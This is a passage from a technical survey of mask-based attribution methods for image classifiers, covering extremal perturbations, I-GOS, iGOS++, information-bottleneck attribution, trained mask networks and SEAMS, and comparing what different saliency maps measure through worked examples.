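Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, published by the same team, differs in some details. It uses the average of the squared differences instead of their sum and raises the weight by 0.35 percent at each step. Over the default 800 steps, the weight grows from 300 to about 4,900. If 1 percent of the mask values are completely wrong, the penalty is 3 points of class score at the start and 49 at the end. The mask can therefore move to a better place early in the search, but by the end the penalty for almost any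 error in area is larger than the gain in class score. The code also flips the image horizontally at every other step as a form of jitter.

### Smooth masks without a smoothness penalty

The set $\mathcal{M}$ replaces total variation. The search adjusts a coarse grid of values $\bar m$, and a fixed operation turns this grid into a smooth mask.

Ordinary smoothing would make it hard to reach 1. Take the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the smoothing kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5). A weighted average gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so the middle pixel is only half visible. Fong and colleagues take the largest weighted value instead:

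$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

This operation, called max-convolution, gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The paper proves that if the kernel $k$ equals 1 at its centre, every grid value of 1 stays 1, and the mask never changes more steeply than the kernel. Every mask in the set is therefore smooth to a known degree.

A plain maximum passes the gradient to only one grid value at each pixel, so the search uses a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values. For two values of 0.90 and 0.85, the setting in the paper gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so both values can change. For values of 1 and 0.5, the average is almost exactly 1.

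In the published code, the grid points are 7 pixels apart, and a single grid value of 1 keeps a disk about 21 pixels wide fully visible, with a soft edge around it. The mask is roughly a union of such disks, which can be separate. In Fong and colleagues' examples, extremal masks covered several objects of the same class, while the 2017 masks always formed one connected region and sometimes missed the object altogether. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the older masks were computed for GoogLeNet and the newer ones for VGG-16.

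### Does a larger region always score higher?

Fixing the area of each mask makes it possible to measure how the class score changes with area. Fong and colleagues found that for 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images, the score rose with the mask's area for all areas below $a^*$. They conclude that the network usually combines evidence monotonically, meaning that more of the best evidence gives a higher score.

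The test was easy for many images. If $a^*$ is 5 or 10 percent, at most one of the six standard areas is smaller, so there is nothing to compare. This is true of 20 of the 58 images for which the supplement lists an area. For another 27, $a^*$ is 20 percent, which leaves only the comparison between 5 and 10 percent. If these proportions hold for the whole collection and the test used the standard areas, about 2.4 percent of the images that allowed a comparison failed. That rate is still low, but it comes mostly from comparisons between very small regions.

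The result also doesn't apply to areas larger than $a^*$. In the porcupine picture, 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole image, so the score must decrease at some point as the area grows from 15 to 100 percent. The extra pixels may contain evidence for other classes, or the blur around the animal may have raised the score.

### The randomization check

Fong and colleagues report that their masks, unlike the results of many modified backward passes, change significantly when random numbers replace the network's weights. The evidence in the supplement is weaker than this suggests, because it shows masks from the hybrid version for only three images (a junco, corn and an Irish terrier) and gives no measure of similarity. When the researchers randomized VGG-16 from the top down, the masks began to look random only once randomization reached the convolutional layers.

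The delay has a good explanation. When only the fully connected layers are randomized, the class score becomes a random combination of features from the trained convolutional layers. These features still respond to objects, so the region that raises the score most will often lie on the object. This doesn't mean that the method ignores the network, because the mask correctly marks the region that most raises the half-random network's score.

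Comparing classes on one unaltered network is more informative, but the supplement has only a handful of pictures that do this. In them, the masks for "chair", "dining table" and "person" mark different places.

### Would no smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues claim that any mask smaller than an extremal mask would give a class score below the target. If this is true, one mask describes the network's response to a whole family of alterations, which is close to the kind of rule that Fong and Vedaldi wanted. But the claim is much harder to prove than that the extremal mask itself reaches the target, which takes only one run of the network. The search would have to find the best possible mask at every smaller area.

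The actual search falls short of this in two ways. It tries only six areas, so if it returns 20 percent, an untested area such as 12 percent might also be enough. At each area, gradient descent finds a local optimum, a mask that small changes can't improve, but a very different mask of the same size might score higher.

Simpler searches have the same weakness. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) analyses a procedure that goes through the inputs one at a time and removes each one if the prediction stays the same without it. Removing any single input from the final set would change the prediction, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose a network recognises an object from region A alone or from B and C together. If the procedure removes A first, it must keep both B and C. The number of such minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

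No efficient algorithm is likely to solve the problem in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs for a ReLU network is NP-complete, even with a single fixed fill. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time. Guaranteeing a set within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of inputs, is also NP-hard for any positive $\varepsilon$. Keeping the whole image comes within a factor of $n$, so any efficient guarantee would be hardly better. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation for a single input, even with only one fill image.

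These theorems concern the worst case and allow any set of pixels, while extremal masks are smooth, so the theorems don't show that the search fails on ordinary photographs. But in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that mask optimizers do miss smaller regions. They divided all 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 7 by 7 patches and looked for the fewest patches that kept at least 90 percent of a VGG network's original class probability. Their beam search builds a region patch by patch and keeps several of the best candidates at each step. It found such a region of at most 10 patches for about 80 percent of the images. Grad-CAM and I-GOS, a later mask optimizer, found one for only about 50 percent.

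Beam search had an advantage, since it tested many combinations directly against this criterion. Even so, a single smaller region that works is enough to disprove the claim about minimality. Shitole and colleagues didn't test extremal perturbations, so the gap may be larger or smaller for that method. Beam search also isn't exhaustive, so even smaller regions may exist.

They also found that some images have more than one sufficient region. With the widest search, 15 percent of the images had two regions with no patch in common and 79 percent had only one. They also report an average of about two per image, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. For an image with two such regions, a preservation mask may show either. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the team behind I-GOS, also reports that for many images the classifier can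 reach a confident prediction in several ways.

Running the search from several starting masks can show that a mask isn't minimal, but it can't prove that one is. According to *Extremal Contours* (2025), its method, which adjusts the outline of a region, is less likely to end in a local optimum when it starts close to the evidence.

Even a perfect search would find only the smallest mask of the permitted kind. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows that networks classified some small CIFAR-10 images with at least 99 percent confidence from a sparse set of pixels, with every other pixel set to zero. A mask made of smooth disks can't isolate scattered pixels like these. Allowing masks of scattered pixels would often give a much smaller result, but people could hardly interpret it, and it may depend on the same kind of artifact as the marks in the maypole's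 sky.

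## Later mask methods and networks trained to predict masks

### A better direction for the search

The 2017 search follows the gradient at the current mask, so it can stop at a poor mask where evidence is redundant. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, noticed that part of the answer is known in advance. The class output is close to its minimum when every mask value is 0 and the whole image is blurred. Their method, I-GOS, therefore averages the gradient over $S = 20$ masks on the line between that point and the current mask $m$:

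$$d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial f_c\big(\Phi(x;\tfrac{s}{S}m)\big)}{\partial m} + \nabla g(m), \qquad m \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(m - \eta d)$$

Here $g$ contains the usual penalties for area and total variation, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the earlier example with two goldfish, the deletion search got stuck when it started with both fish fully visible, because the ordinary gradient of the output is zero there. The averaged gradient used by I-GOS is about 0.17 for each fish, which outweighs the penalty of 0.1 for removing a fish, so I-GOS starts to remove both.

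A small step in this direction would still raise the objective, because removing a share $\delta$ of each fish changes it by $\delta(0.2-\delta)$, which is positive until a fifth of each fish is gone. I-GOS therefore uses a line search, which tries a large step first and shrinks it until the objective falls by a required amount. If no step achieves this, it takes the smallest one allowed.

I-GOS adds different random noise to the image at each of the 20 points to discourage adversarial masks. Qi and colleagues compared several versions of I-GOS with the 2017 search on 5,000 ImageNet images, using VGG-19. Lower values are better in the deletion test. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher values are better.

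| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| I-GOS with a fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |
| I-GOS without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |

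I-GOS is better on every measure, but the integrated gradient may not account for most of the improvement. At the higher resolution, I-GOS without noise has almost the same insertion score as the 2017 search. At the lower resolution, most of the insertion gain disappears with a fixed step size. No version combines the noise and the line search with the ordinary gradient, which would have isolated the effect of the integrated gradient.

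The last row shows why a deletion score alone is misleading. Without the total variation penalty, deletion improves slightly but insertion gets much worse, as expected from adversarial masks. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the search without noise seemed to lower the class output by breaking each leg at one point, while the mask found with noise covered the entire legs.

The final objective values are more direct evidence that I-GOS finds better optima. With the same penalties on a 28 by 28 mask, I-GOS reached a lower objective than the 2017 search (0.224 versus 0.335), and its objective was also lower at two stronger settings. I-GOS needed about 13 steps and 6 seconds per image, while the older search took 500 steps and 14 to 17 seconds.

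Qi and colleagues have no proof that I-GOS converges, and the method still sometimes stops at a local optimum. It also tends to fail when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. This is a serious limitation because wrong predictions are often the ones that most need explaining. XAITK's software documentation page *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)* also warns of these failures and attributes them to the path from the image to the baseline.

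### Deleting and preserving with one mask

A deletion search rewards any change that lowers the class output, including an artifact. *iGOS++* (2020) therefore adds a second requirement: the removed part must be enough for the class on its own. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_m\; f_c(\Phi(x;m)) - f_c(\Phi(x;1-m)) + g(m)$$

A few marks in the sky can stop a network from detecting a maypole, but the network will not detect one when shown only those pieces of sky. The method also uses a smoothness penalty that lets the mask change more sharply where the image does.

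Combining the two problems also changes which evidence the mask marks. Preservation alone marks only one goldfish if either is enough for the network, and deletion alone marks only one if the network needs both. With the same penalty of 0.1 per fish, the combined objective for both networks is 1 if the mask marks neither fish, 0.1 if it marks one and −0.8 if it marks both. The mask therefore marks both fish in either case, but it can't show whether the network needs one or two.

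*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66 to 73 percent with a 7 by 7 mask, and from 59 to 72 percent with masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Some improvement is unsurprising because the new term optimises almost exactly what the insertion test measures.

A fine mask can reveal that a network relies on a shortcut when a coarse map does not. The researchers applied iGOS++ to chest X-rays, using a network that had learned to recognise COVID-19 from more than 10,000 images. The masks sometimes marked printed characters on the X-ray, while Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the general chest area.

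### Measuring what gets through in bits

The weights in these objectives still trade quantities without a common unit. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replaced the area penalty with a limit on information. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), leaves the image alone and masks the values inside one layer of the network. If $h_i$ is one of those values, the next layer receives

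$$z_i = m_i h_i + (1-m_i)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over many images. At $m_i = 1$ the original value gets through. At $m_i = 0$ only noise does, and the noise has the typical size for that position, so later layers receive fairly ordinary input.

The amount of information that gets through is the divergence between the distribution of $z_i$ for this image and the distribution of pure noise. If $h_i$ lies $r_i$ standard deviations from its mean, this works out to

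$$I_i = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(-\ln(1-m_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-m_i)^2 + m_i^2 r_i^2 - 1\big]\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

At $m_i = 0.5$, a value two standard deviations from its mean transmits 1.18 bits, and a value exactly at its mean transmits 0.46 bits. At $m_i = 0$ both transmit nothing. IBA searches for the mask that minimises

$$-\log P_c + \beta \sum_i I_i$$

The first term keeps the class probability high, so this is a preservation problem. The search starts with $m_i \approx 0.993$ everywhere and takes ten steps, each averaged over ten copies with different noise. To get a map, IBA adds up the bits at each position of the layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In one picture, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

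The calculation treats the values in the layer as independent, which can only overestimate the information, so a total of zero bits at a position means that no information gets through there. If the class probability is still high, the network does not need the information at that position for its prediction.

However, this doesn't mean that the network ignores the region in the original image. Schulz and colleagues state that the network may still use the information when there is no noise, and that IBA may discard some of the evidence if a picture contains several objects of the same class. One of the two goldfish could therefore get a score of zero. The guarantee applies to positions in an intermediate layer rather than to pixels. Each position draws on an area of the image larger than its own cell, so a pixel in a cell that scores zero may still contribute through neighbouring positions.

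The scores are in bits, which makes the map easier to interpret than a weighted sum of area and smoothness, but how much information it shows still depends on the choice of $\beta$. Schulz and colleagues tried several settings, scored them on a test that removes parts of the image, and chose $\beta = 10/k$, where $k$ is the number of values in the layer. At $\beta = 1000/k$, the search discarded all the information and the class probability fell to zero.

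### Searching over masks of every size

Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency As A Schedule*, remove the area penalty altogether by optimising an order in which to reveal the pixels. The search adjusts one array of priorities, $q$, which it smooths and turns into a series of masks:

$$m_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q - t_k)$$

The higher the threshold $t_k$, the smaller the mask. The software sets the thresholds so that 20 masks range from an empty to a complete image in equal steps, and it resets them whenever the priorities change. The search then maximises the sum of the class scores for all 20 masked images. Because the sum includes every mask size, the search can't replace small masks with large ones, so the objective needs no weight for area.

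The drawback is the assumption that every larger mask contains the smaller ones. Suppose region A is the best small region, but B and C together are the best region of twice the size. No single order of pixels can produce both. Singh and Namboodiri think it reasonable that an important region should remain important when more of the image is visible, and this is probably true for many pictures.

They measured the method against gradient methods and Grad-CAM, using only small images from MNIST and two CIFAR collections. They compared it with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only by eye, so the results don't show whether removing the penalty gives better masks than tuning it.

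### Training a second network to produce the mask

All of these searches start again for every image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, instead trained a second network to produce the mask in one forward pass. It receives an image and a class, and its training minimises

$$-\log P_{\text{kept}} + 5\,P_{\text{rest}}^{\,0.3} + 10\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + 0.001\,\mathrm{mean}(m)$$

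Here $P_{\text{kept}}$ is the class probability when the classifier sees only the region that the mask keeps, and $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability when it sees only the rest of the image. Minimizing the first term favors a kept region that is sufficient for the classifier to recognize the class, and minimizing the second favors a remainder that is not. Because of the exponent of 0.3, lowering $P_{\text{rest}}$ still has a substantial effect when it is already low. For example, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 halves the second term. The last two terms penalize the mask's total variation and average value, which keeps the mask smooth and small.

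Dabkowski and Gal trained one mask network per classifier, using 250,000 ImageNet images. They filled the removed region of each image with either a strong blur or a random colour and noise, so that the mask network couldn't adapt to a single fill. Training requires gradients through the classifier, but the finished mask network works without the classifier and processes more than 100 images per second.

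Besides being faster, networks trained to predict masks can be expected to produce better masks. A search for a single image's mask can fit an adversarial pattern to that image. A network that has to produce masks for thousands of images can't do this as easily, so training on many images acts as a form of regularisation.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, extended the idea to pictures with several labelled objects. Their mask network, the Explainer, produces one mask for every class at once. During training, the software merges the masks of all the classes in the picture's labels into one target mask, and merges the other masks into a non-target mask. The loss has four parts:

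- a classification loss, which is low if the classifier recognises all the labelled classes, and no others, from the target mask alone;
- an entropy loss, which pushes the classifier toward equal probabilities for all classes when it sees only the rest of the image;
- an area loss, which keeps both merged masks small and holds each labelled class's mask between a minimum and a maximum size;
- a smoothness loss, which is the total variation of both merged masks.

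The Explainer learns from the same images and labels that trained the classifier. Training took up to 12 hours on PASCAL VOC and up to two days on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. Once trained, it produced masks for 210 VOC images in 8 seconds, while extremal perturbations took almost six hours for the same images. At those speeds, 12 hours of training saves time overall only after about 420 images, so a direct search is faster for occasional explanations.

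### Does the second network explain the classifier?

A mask network can lower its loss by learning where objects usually are. If its mask covers the whole dog, the classifier will almost certainly recognise a dog inside the mask and miss it outside, whichever part of the dog it relies on. The area penalty discourages this, but Dabkowski and Gal gave it a weight of only 0.001.

In the first attempts, the mask network always received the correct class during training, and it ignored the class and masked the most prominent object. Supplying a wrong class 30 percent of the time, and training the network to produce an empty mask for it, fixed this. The masks then depend on the class, but the network learns which objects are present rather than what the classifier responds to. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for a dog, this training does little to make the mask network mark the shadow.

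The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were also very similar. This may be because the two classifiers use the same evidence, but it could also be because both mask networks were built on the same ResNet-50, already trained to recognise ImageNet objects. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their mask network may have biases of its own. They obtained clear masks on CIFAR-10 without any pretrained part, which shows that the method doesn't depend on pretraining. But the mask network could still learn to recognise objects during its own training.

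Stalder and colleagues trained the Explainer from scratch to avoid this kind of leak, and their evidence is better. On pictures of cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73 percent with no mask, 61 percent with the cat mask and 6 percent with the dog mask. When they trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the probability was still 59 percent with the dog mask, so those masks barely separated the two animals.

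In one picture without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of more than 60 percent, and the Explainer marked a substantial area for that class. The Explainer had evidently learned something about the classifier's mistakes as well as about objects. For trains, it and all the other methods in the comparison also marked the tracks.

In a few other pictures, however, the Explainer's strongest mask belonged to a class the classifier hadn't ranked first. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier does. Training with the true labels encourages this, because the loss rewards a mask for every labelled object, even one the classifier missed. They chose the true labels partly to get masks for such missed objects, and note that if the classifier makes many false detections, its own predictions could be used instead.

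The usual parameter randomization test can't settle the matter, because a finished mask network of this kind never runs the classifier, so randomizing the classifier's weights leaves every mask unchanged. A fair test would train a new mask network for the randomized classifier. Schulz and colleagues had a similar problem with a version of IBA in which a small network predicts the mask from the classifier's internal values. They warned that its randomization results meant little because they hadn't retrained the small network. That version also located objects less well than the version that searches for a mask separately for each image. With ResNet-50, 48 percent of its highest-scoring pixels fell inside the object's box, compared with 62 percent for the search.

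A predicted mask is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Running the classifier on the kept region shows whether that region is sufficient for the prediction, and running it on the rest of the image shows whether removing the region destroys the prediction. These tests take only two forward passes, but they do not show whether a much smaller region would give the same results.

### Preserving any output of a vision transformer

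The methods described so far explain a class score, but many current vision transformers are encoders that produce embeddings (lists of numbers that describe an image) instead of class scores. SEAMS, the 2026 method from *What Pixels Are Enough?*, takes any output that the software can compute gradients for and searches for a small region of the image that preserves it.

The search adjusts one number $\ell$ per pixel and a budget $\alpha$, which limits the average mask value. It computes the mask in three steps:

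$$u = \log(1+e^{\ell}), \qquad \bar u = \alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)}, \qquad m = \mathrm{clip}(\bar u, 0, 1)$$

The first step makes all the values positive, the second scales them so that their average equals the budget, and the third cuts off everything above 1. For example, with a budget of 0.5, four pixels with $u = (3, 1, 1, 1)$ give the mask (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33). If the first value rises to 9, the mask becomes (1, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17). The first pixel stays at 1 because it was already fully visible, and the others lose half of their visibility. Raising one pixel's value thus reduces the share of the budget left for the others, and the final masks are usually close to 0 or 1 without the sorting step that extremal perturbations use.

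The fill combines two altered versions of the same picture:

$$\tilde x = m \odot x + m' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + (1-m-m') \odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad m' = \min(1-m,\, \alpha)$$

Here $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a distorted copy: rotated, rescaled, swirled, recoloured and partly covered. The random settings for these distortions change at every step. It is meant to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The blurred copy $x_{\text{blur}}$ preserves the rough layout and reduces artifacts.

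The budget $\alpha$ also sets the strength of the distorted copy, because a fully removed pixel is a mixture of $\alpha$ parts distorted copy and $1-\alpha$ parts blur. The search starts at $\alpha = 0.25$, but when the target was a class probability on ViT-S/16, the final budget averaged only 0.017 over ten images, so the fill was almost pure blur by the end.

If $g$ is the output to preserve, SEAMS minimises

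$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\lVert g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\rVert^2\big] + 2\alpha$$

where $A$ is a random crop, rotation, flip or mild change of colour. The search takes 2,000 steps, each with four distorted copies. The output $g$ can be the probability of one class, the embedding in the class token or the vectors of all the patch tokens.

These choices produce different masks. In a photograph of a sundae, ViT-S/16 gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for the embedding covered both the scoop and the sauce, with a budget of 0.105. The mask for "ice cream" marked mainly the white scoop (budget 0.016), and the mask for "chocolate sauce" marked mainly the brown drizzle (budget 0.014). The masks for a single unaltered network therefore depend on the class.

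Mask sizes are harder to compare between targets because the weight on the budget is 2 for all of them, while a squared difference in probability and a squared distance between embeddings have different scales. If the class probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, for instance, the first term rises by only 0.01, and shrinking the mask by half a percent of the image is enough to offset that. This mismatch may explain part of the difference between 0.016 and 0.105.

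Whether a SEAMS mask is sufficient also depends on what fills the area around it. Over ten images, the masked pictures kept an average class probability of 0.93 with blur around the mask but only 0.68 with grey. For a picture of a spaniel, the figures were 0.93 and 0.34. Grey may lower the probability by making the picture look strange, but the researchers take the gap as a sign of how much the masks rely on the blurred surroundings.

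### How far SEAMS masks agree

The researchers repeated the search with five random seeds and compared the masks. They then compared masks for ViT-S/16 with masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. They also replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and repeated the search on 100 images. The overlap in the table is the area two masks share, divided by the area they cover together.

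| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, different seeds | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Trained and fully random network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence, since random variation in the search is too small to explain the disagreement. But all five seeds start from the same uniform mask and differ only in the random alterations. An image often has several sufficient regions, and searches from the same start may keep finding the same one. The agreement between seeds shows that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out other regions the network could use.

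A transfer test gives another reason for caution. On 100 images, the researchers kept the top 10 percent of pixels, filled in the rest from their surroundings and measured the class probability. ViT-S/16 retained 59 percent with its own masks and 60 percent with those made for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny retained 68 percent with its own masks and 54 percent with those made for ViT-S/16. This fill can partly rebuild an image from scattered random pixels, and keeping those instead gave 52 percent for ViT-S/16 and 44 percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. At least for the transformer, the other network's masks worked just as well as its own, so different masks need not mean that the networks use different evidence.

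The randomization result shows that SEAMS is not simply an edge detector, because the trained and random networks select almost entirely different regions. But the correlation between the trained and random networks, 0.28, is about as high as the correlation between two trained networks. Some of that agreement probably comes from the image or the search procedure, so a correlation near 0.3 is weak evidence that two networks have learned anything in common. Overlap distinguishes the two comparisons better. It is 0.12 to 0.13 between trained networks and 0.04 between the trained and random networks. Randomizing every weight is also the easiest version of the test to pass, and it doesn't show whether the masks would change if only the last layers were random.

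In principle, the same loss could preserve the probability that a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input, gives to a particular answer. But the SEAMS paper reports experiments only on image encoders and leaves video, multimodal and generative models to future work.

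## What question each kind of map answers

Two attribution maps of the same image and network can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods behind them measure different things. Most maps measure one of five:

- Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- Contribution is a pixel's share of the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline. The shares of all the pixels add up to that difference.
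- The average effect of presence is the mean output over altered copies that keep the pixel, sometimes minus the mean over copies that hide it.
- A region is sufficient if the output stays above a chosen threshold when a fill replaces everything else.
- A region is necessary if the output falls below the threshold when a fill replaces only that region.

Sufficiency and necessity are properties of whole regions, so they don't give each pixel a score. A region is necessary exactly when the rest of the image is not sufficient. Sensitivity is different from both. *What Pixels Are Enough?* points out that a small change to a pixel can strongly affect the output even if other parts of the image carry the same information.

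### Two pixels that each suffice

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a tiny network in which these quantities come apart:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Both pixels have the value 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 when at least one pixel is visible, as in the picture with two goldfish.

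At (1, 1), the value entering the ReLU is −1. Small changes to either pixel leave it negative, so the gradient is 0 for both. Setting one pixel to 0 raises that value only to 0 and leaves $y$ at 1, so single-pixel occlusion also gives 0 for both pixels.

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all attribute 1/2 to each pixel. Along the Integrated Gradients path, the output rises for the first half, where each pixel's gradient is 1, and then stays flat, so the average gradient is 1/2. Each pixel's Shapley value is 1/2 because the pixel comes first in half of the orders. The ReLU goes through the same change as in the earlier DeepLIFT example, so the Rescale multiplier is again 1/2.

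RISE (Petsiuk et al.) gives both pixels a score of 1, because the output is 1 whenever the mask keeps either of them. If each pixel is kept with probability 1/2, a third pixel with no influence on the output scores 3/4, because three of the four combinations of the other two pixels leave at least one visible.

As with the goldfish, the best preservation mask keeps just one of the two pixels, either one, while the best deletion mask removes both. For preservation, keeping half of each pixel is just as good, unless the method pushes mask values to 0 or 1.

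The table adds a second network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which needs both pixels.

| Quantity | Method | Either pixel is enough | Both pixels are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Necessity of a single pixel | Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Contribution | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
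| Average effect of presence | RISE | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Sufficiency | Preservation mask | Keeps one of the two | Keeps both |
| Necessity of a region | Deletion mask | Removes both | Removes one of the two |

The contribution methods again fail to distinguish the two networks. A preservation mask that keeps only pixel 1 does not show whether the network ignores pixel 2 or treats it as a substitute. A deletion mask does, because it removes only pixel 1 if the network ignores pixel 2, and both pixels if they are substitutes.

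### Several objects of one kind

Suppose a photograph shows 20 dogs and any one of them is enough for the network to predict the class. Each dog then has a Shapley value of 0.05 and a RISE score of 1. A preservation mask may show a single dog, while a deletion mask has to cover all 20. Someone who sees only the preservation mask could easily conclude that the network overlooked the other 19.

Whether the dogs are interchangeable can depend on which output the method records. Suppose each of two dogs adds 5 to the class score for "dog", and the only other class has a score of 0. The probability of "dog" is 0.993 with one dog and 0.99995 with both. Hiding one dog halves the class score but lowers the probability by less than 0.01. Occlusion therefore highlights both dogs if it records the class score, but barely highlights either if it records the probability.

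The same ambiguity arises with parts of a single object. *What Pixels Are Enough?* credits a 2019 method called Sufficient Input Subsets with formalising the search for minimal sets of features that preserve a prediction. Searching for several such sets by removing each region once it is found can only find regions that don't overlap. If the prediction needs any two of three patches A, B and C, there are three minimal sufficient regions (A and B, A and C, B and C). Once the search finds and removes A and B, only C is left, which isn't enough, so it finds only one of the three.

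The beam search by Shitole and colleagues found only one region in most images when it counted only regions with no patches in common. Those images may still have several minimal regions that overlap. The researchers arranged such regions in a graph, which presents them better than a single map when there are many.

Comparing networks raises a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally accurate networks recognise dogs by their ears, but one relies more on the left ear and the other on the right. A faithful ranking would differ between the networks, so a ranking that stays the same must either misrepresent one of them or leave the ears unranked. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so small differences in their rank are weak evidence about the task in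 general.

### More than one way to divide the output

A pixel's contribution to the output has no single definition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two pixel values. For an image of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to the first pixel, while Shapley values credit 1/2 to each. The paper calls the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

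They do object to DeepLIFT and LRP on a different ground: two networks that produce the same output for every possible input can get different maps. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The two versions compute the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but DeepLIFT with Rescale gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first and 2 and −1 for the second. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how the output depends on the image, but less so for someone studying how a particular network computes it.

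Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, offer a common account of many of these differences. They split the output into effects of single pixels, $\psi(i)$, and effects that arise only when all the pixels in a set $S$ are present, $J(S)$:

$$f(x) = f(\bar x) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

Each method's score is then a weighted sum of these effects. In the network where either pixel is enough, each pixel has an effect of 1 on its own, and the interaction is −1 because the two together still produce only 1. In the network that needs both pixels, the single effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. Occlusion gives each pixel its own effect plus the whole interaction, so each pixel scores 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. Shapley values give each pixel its own effect plus half the interaction, so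 each pixel scores 1/2 in both networks.

Integrated Gradients divides the credit for an interaction in proportion to the pixels' exponents. For a term such as $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, it gives the three pixels 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the credit, while Shapley values give each 1/3. Deng and colleagues prefer Shapley values for images because they expect Integrated Gradients to favour pixels with high values. It doesn't always do so. In the example with values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the lower one.

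They also propose three principles for a faithful method. It should account for nearly the whole output, assign no part of an effect to pixels that aren't involved in it, and assign each effect exactly once. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three. Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and Grad-CAM fail the first, alpha-beta LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition fail the second, and single-pixel occlusion fails the third because it counts an interaction once for every pixel in it. These are failures only if the map is supposed to divide up the output. Occlusion measures what happens when one pixel disappears, so it should count the whole interaction each time.

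The account is least convincing for gradient times input. Deng and colleagues identify this method with the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion around the baseline. In the network where either pixel is enough, the slope at the baseline is 1 for each pixel, so those terms are 1 and 1, but gradient times input at the image gives 0 and 0. In their numerical check of seven methods, the errors stayed below 3 percent. But the check used polynomials and small sigmoid networks, with a baseline made by adding noise to the image itself, so it doesn't test such cases.

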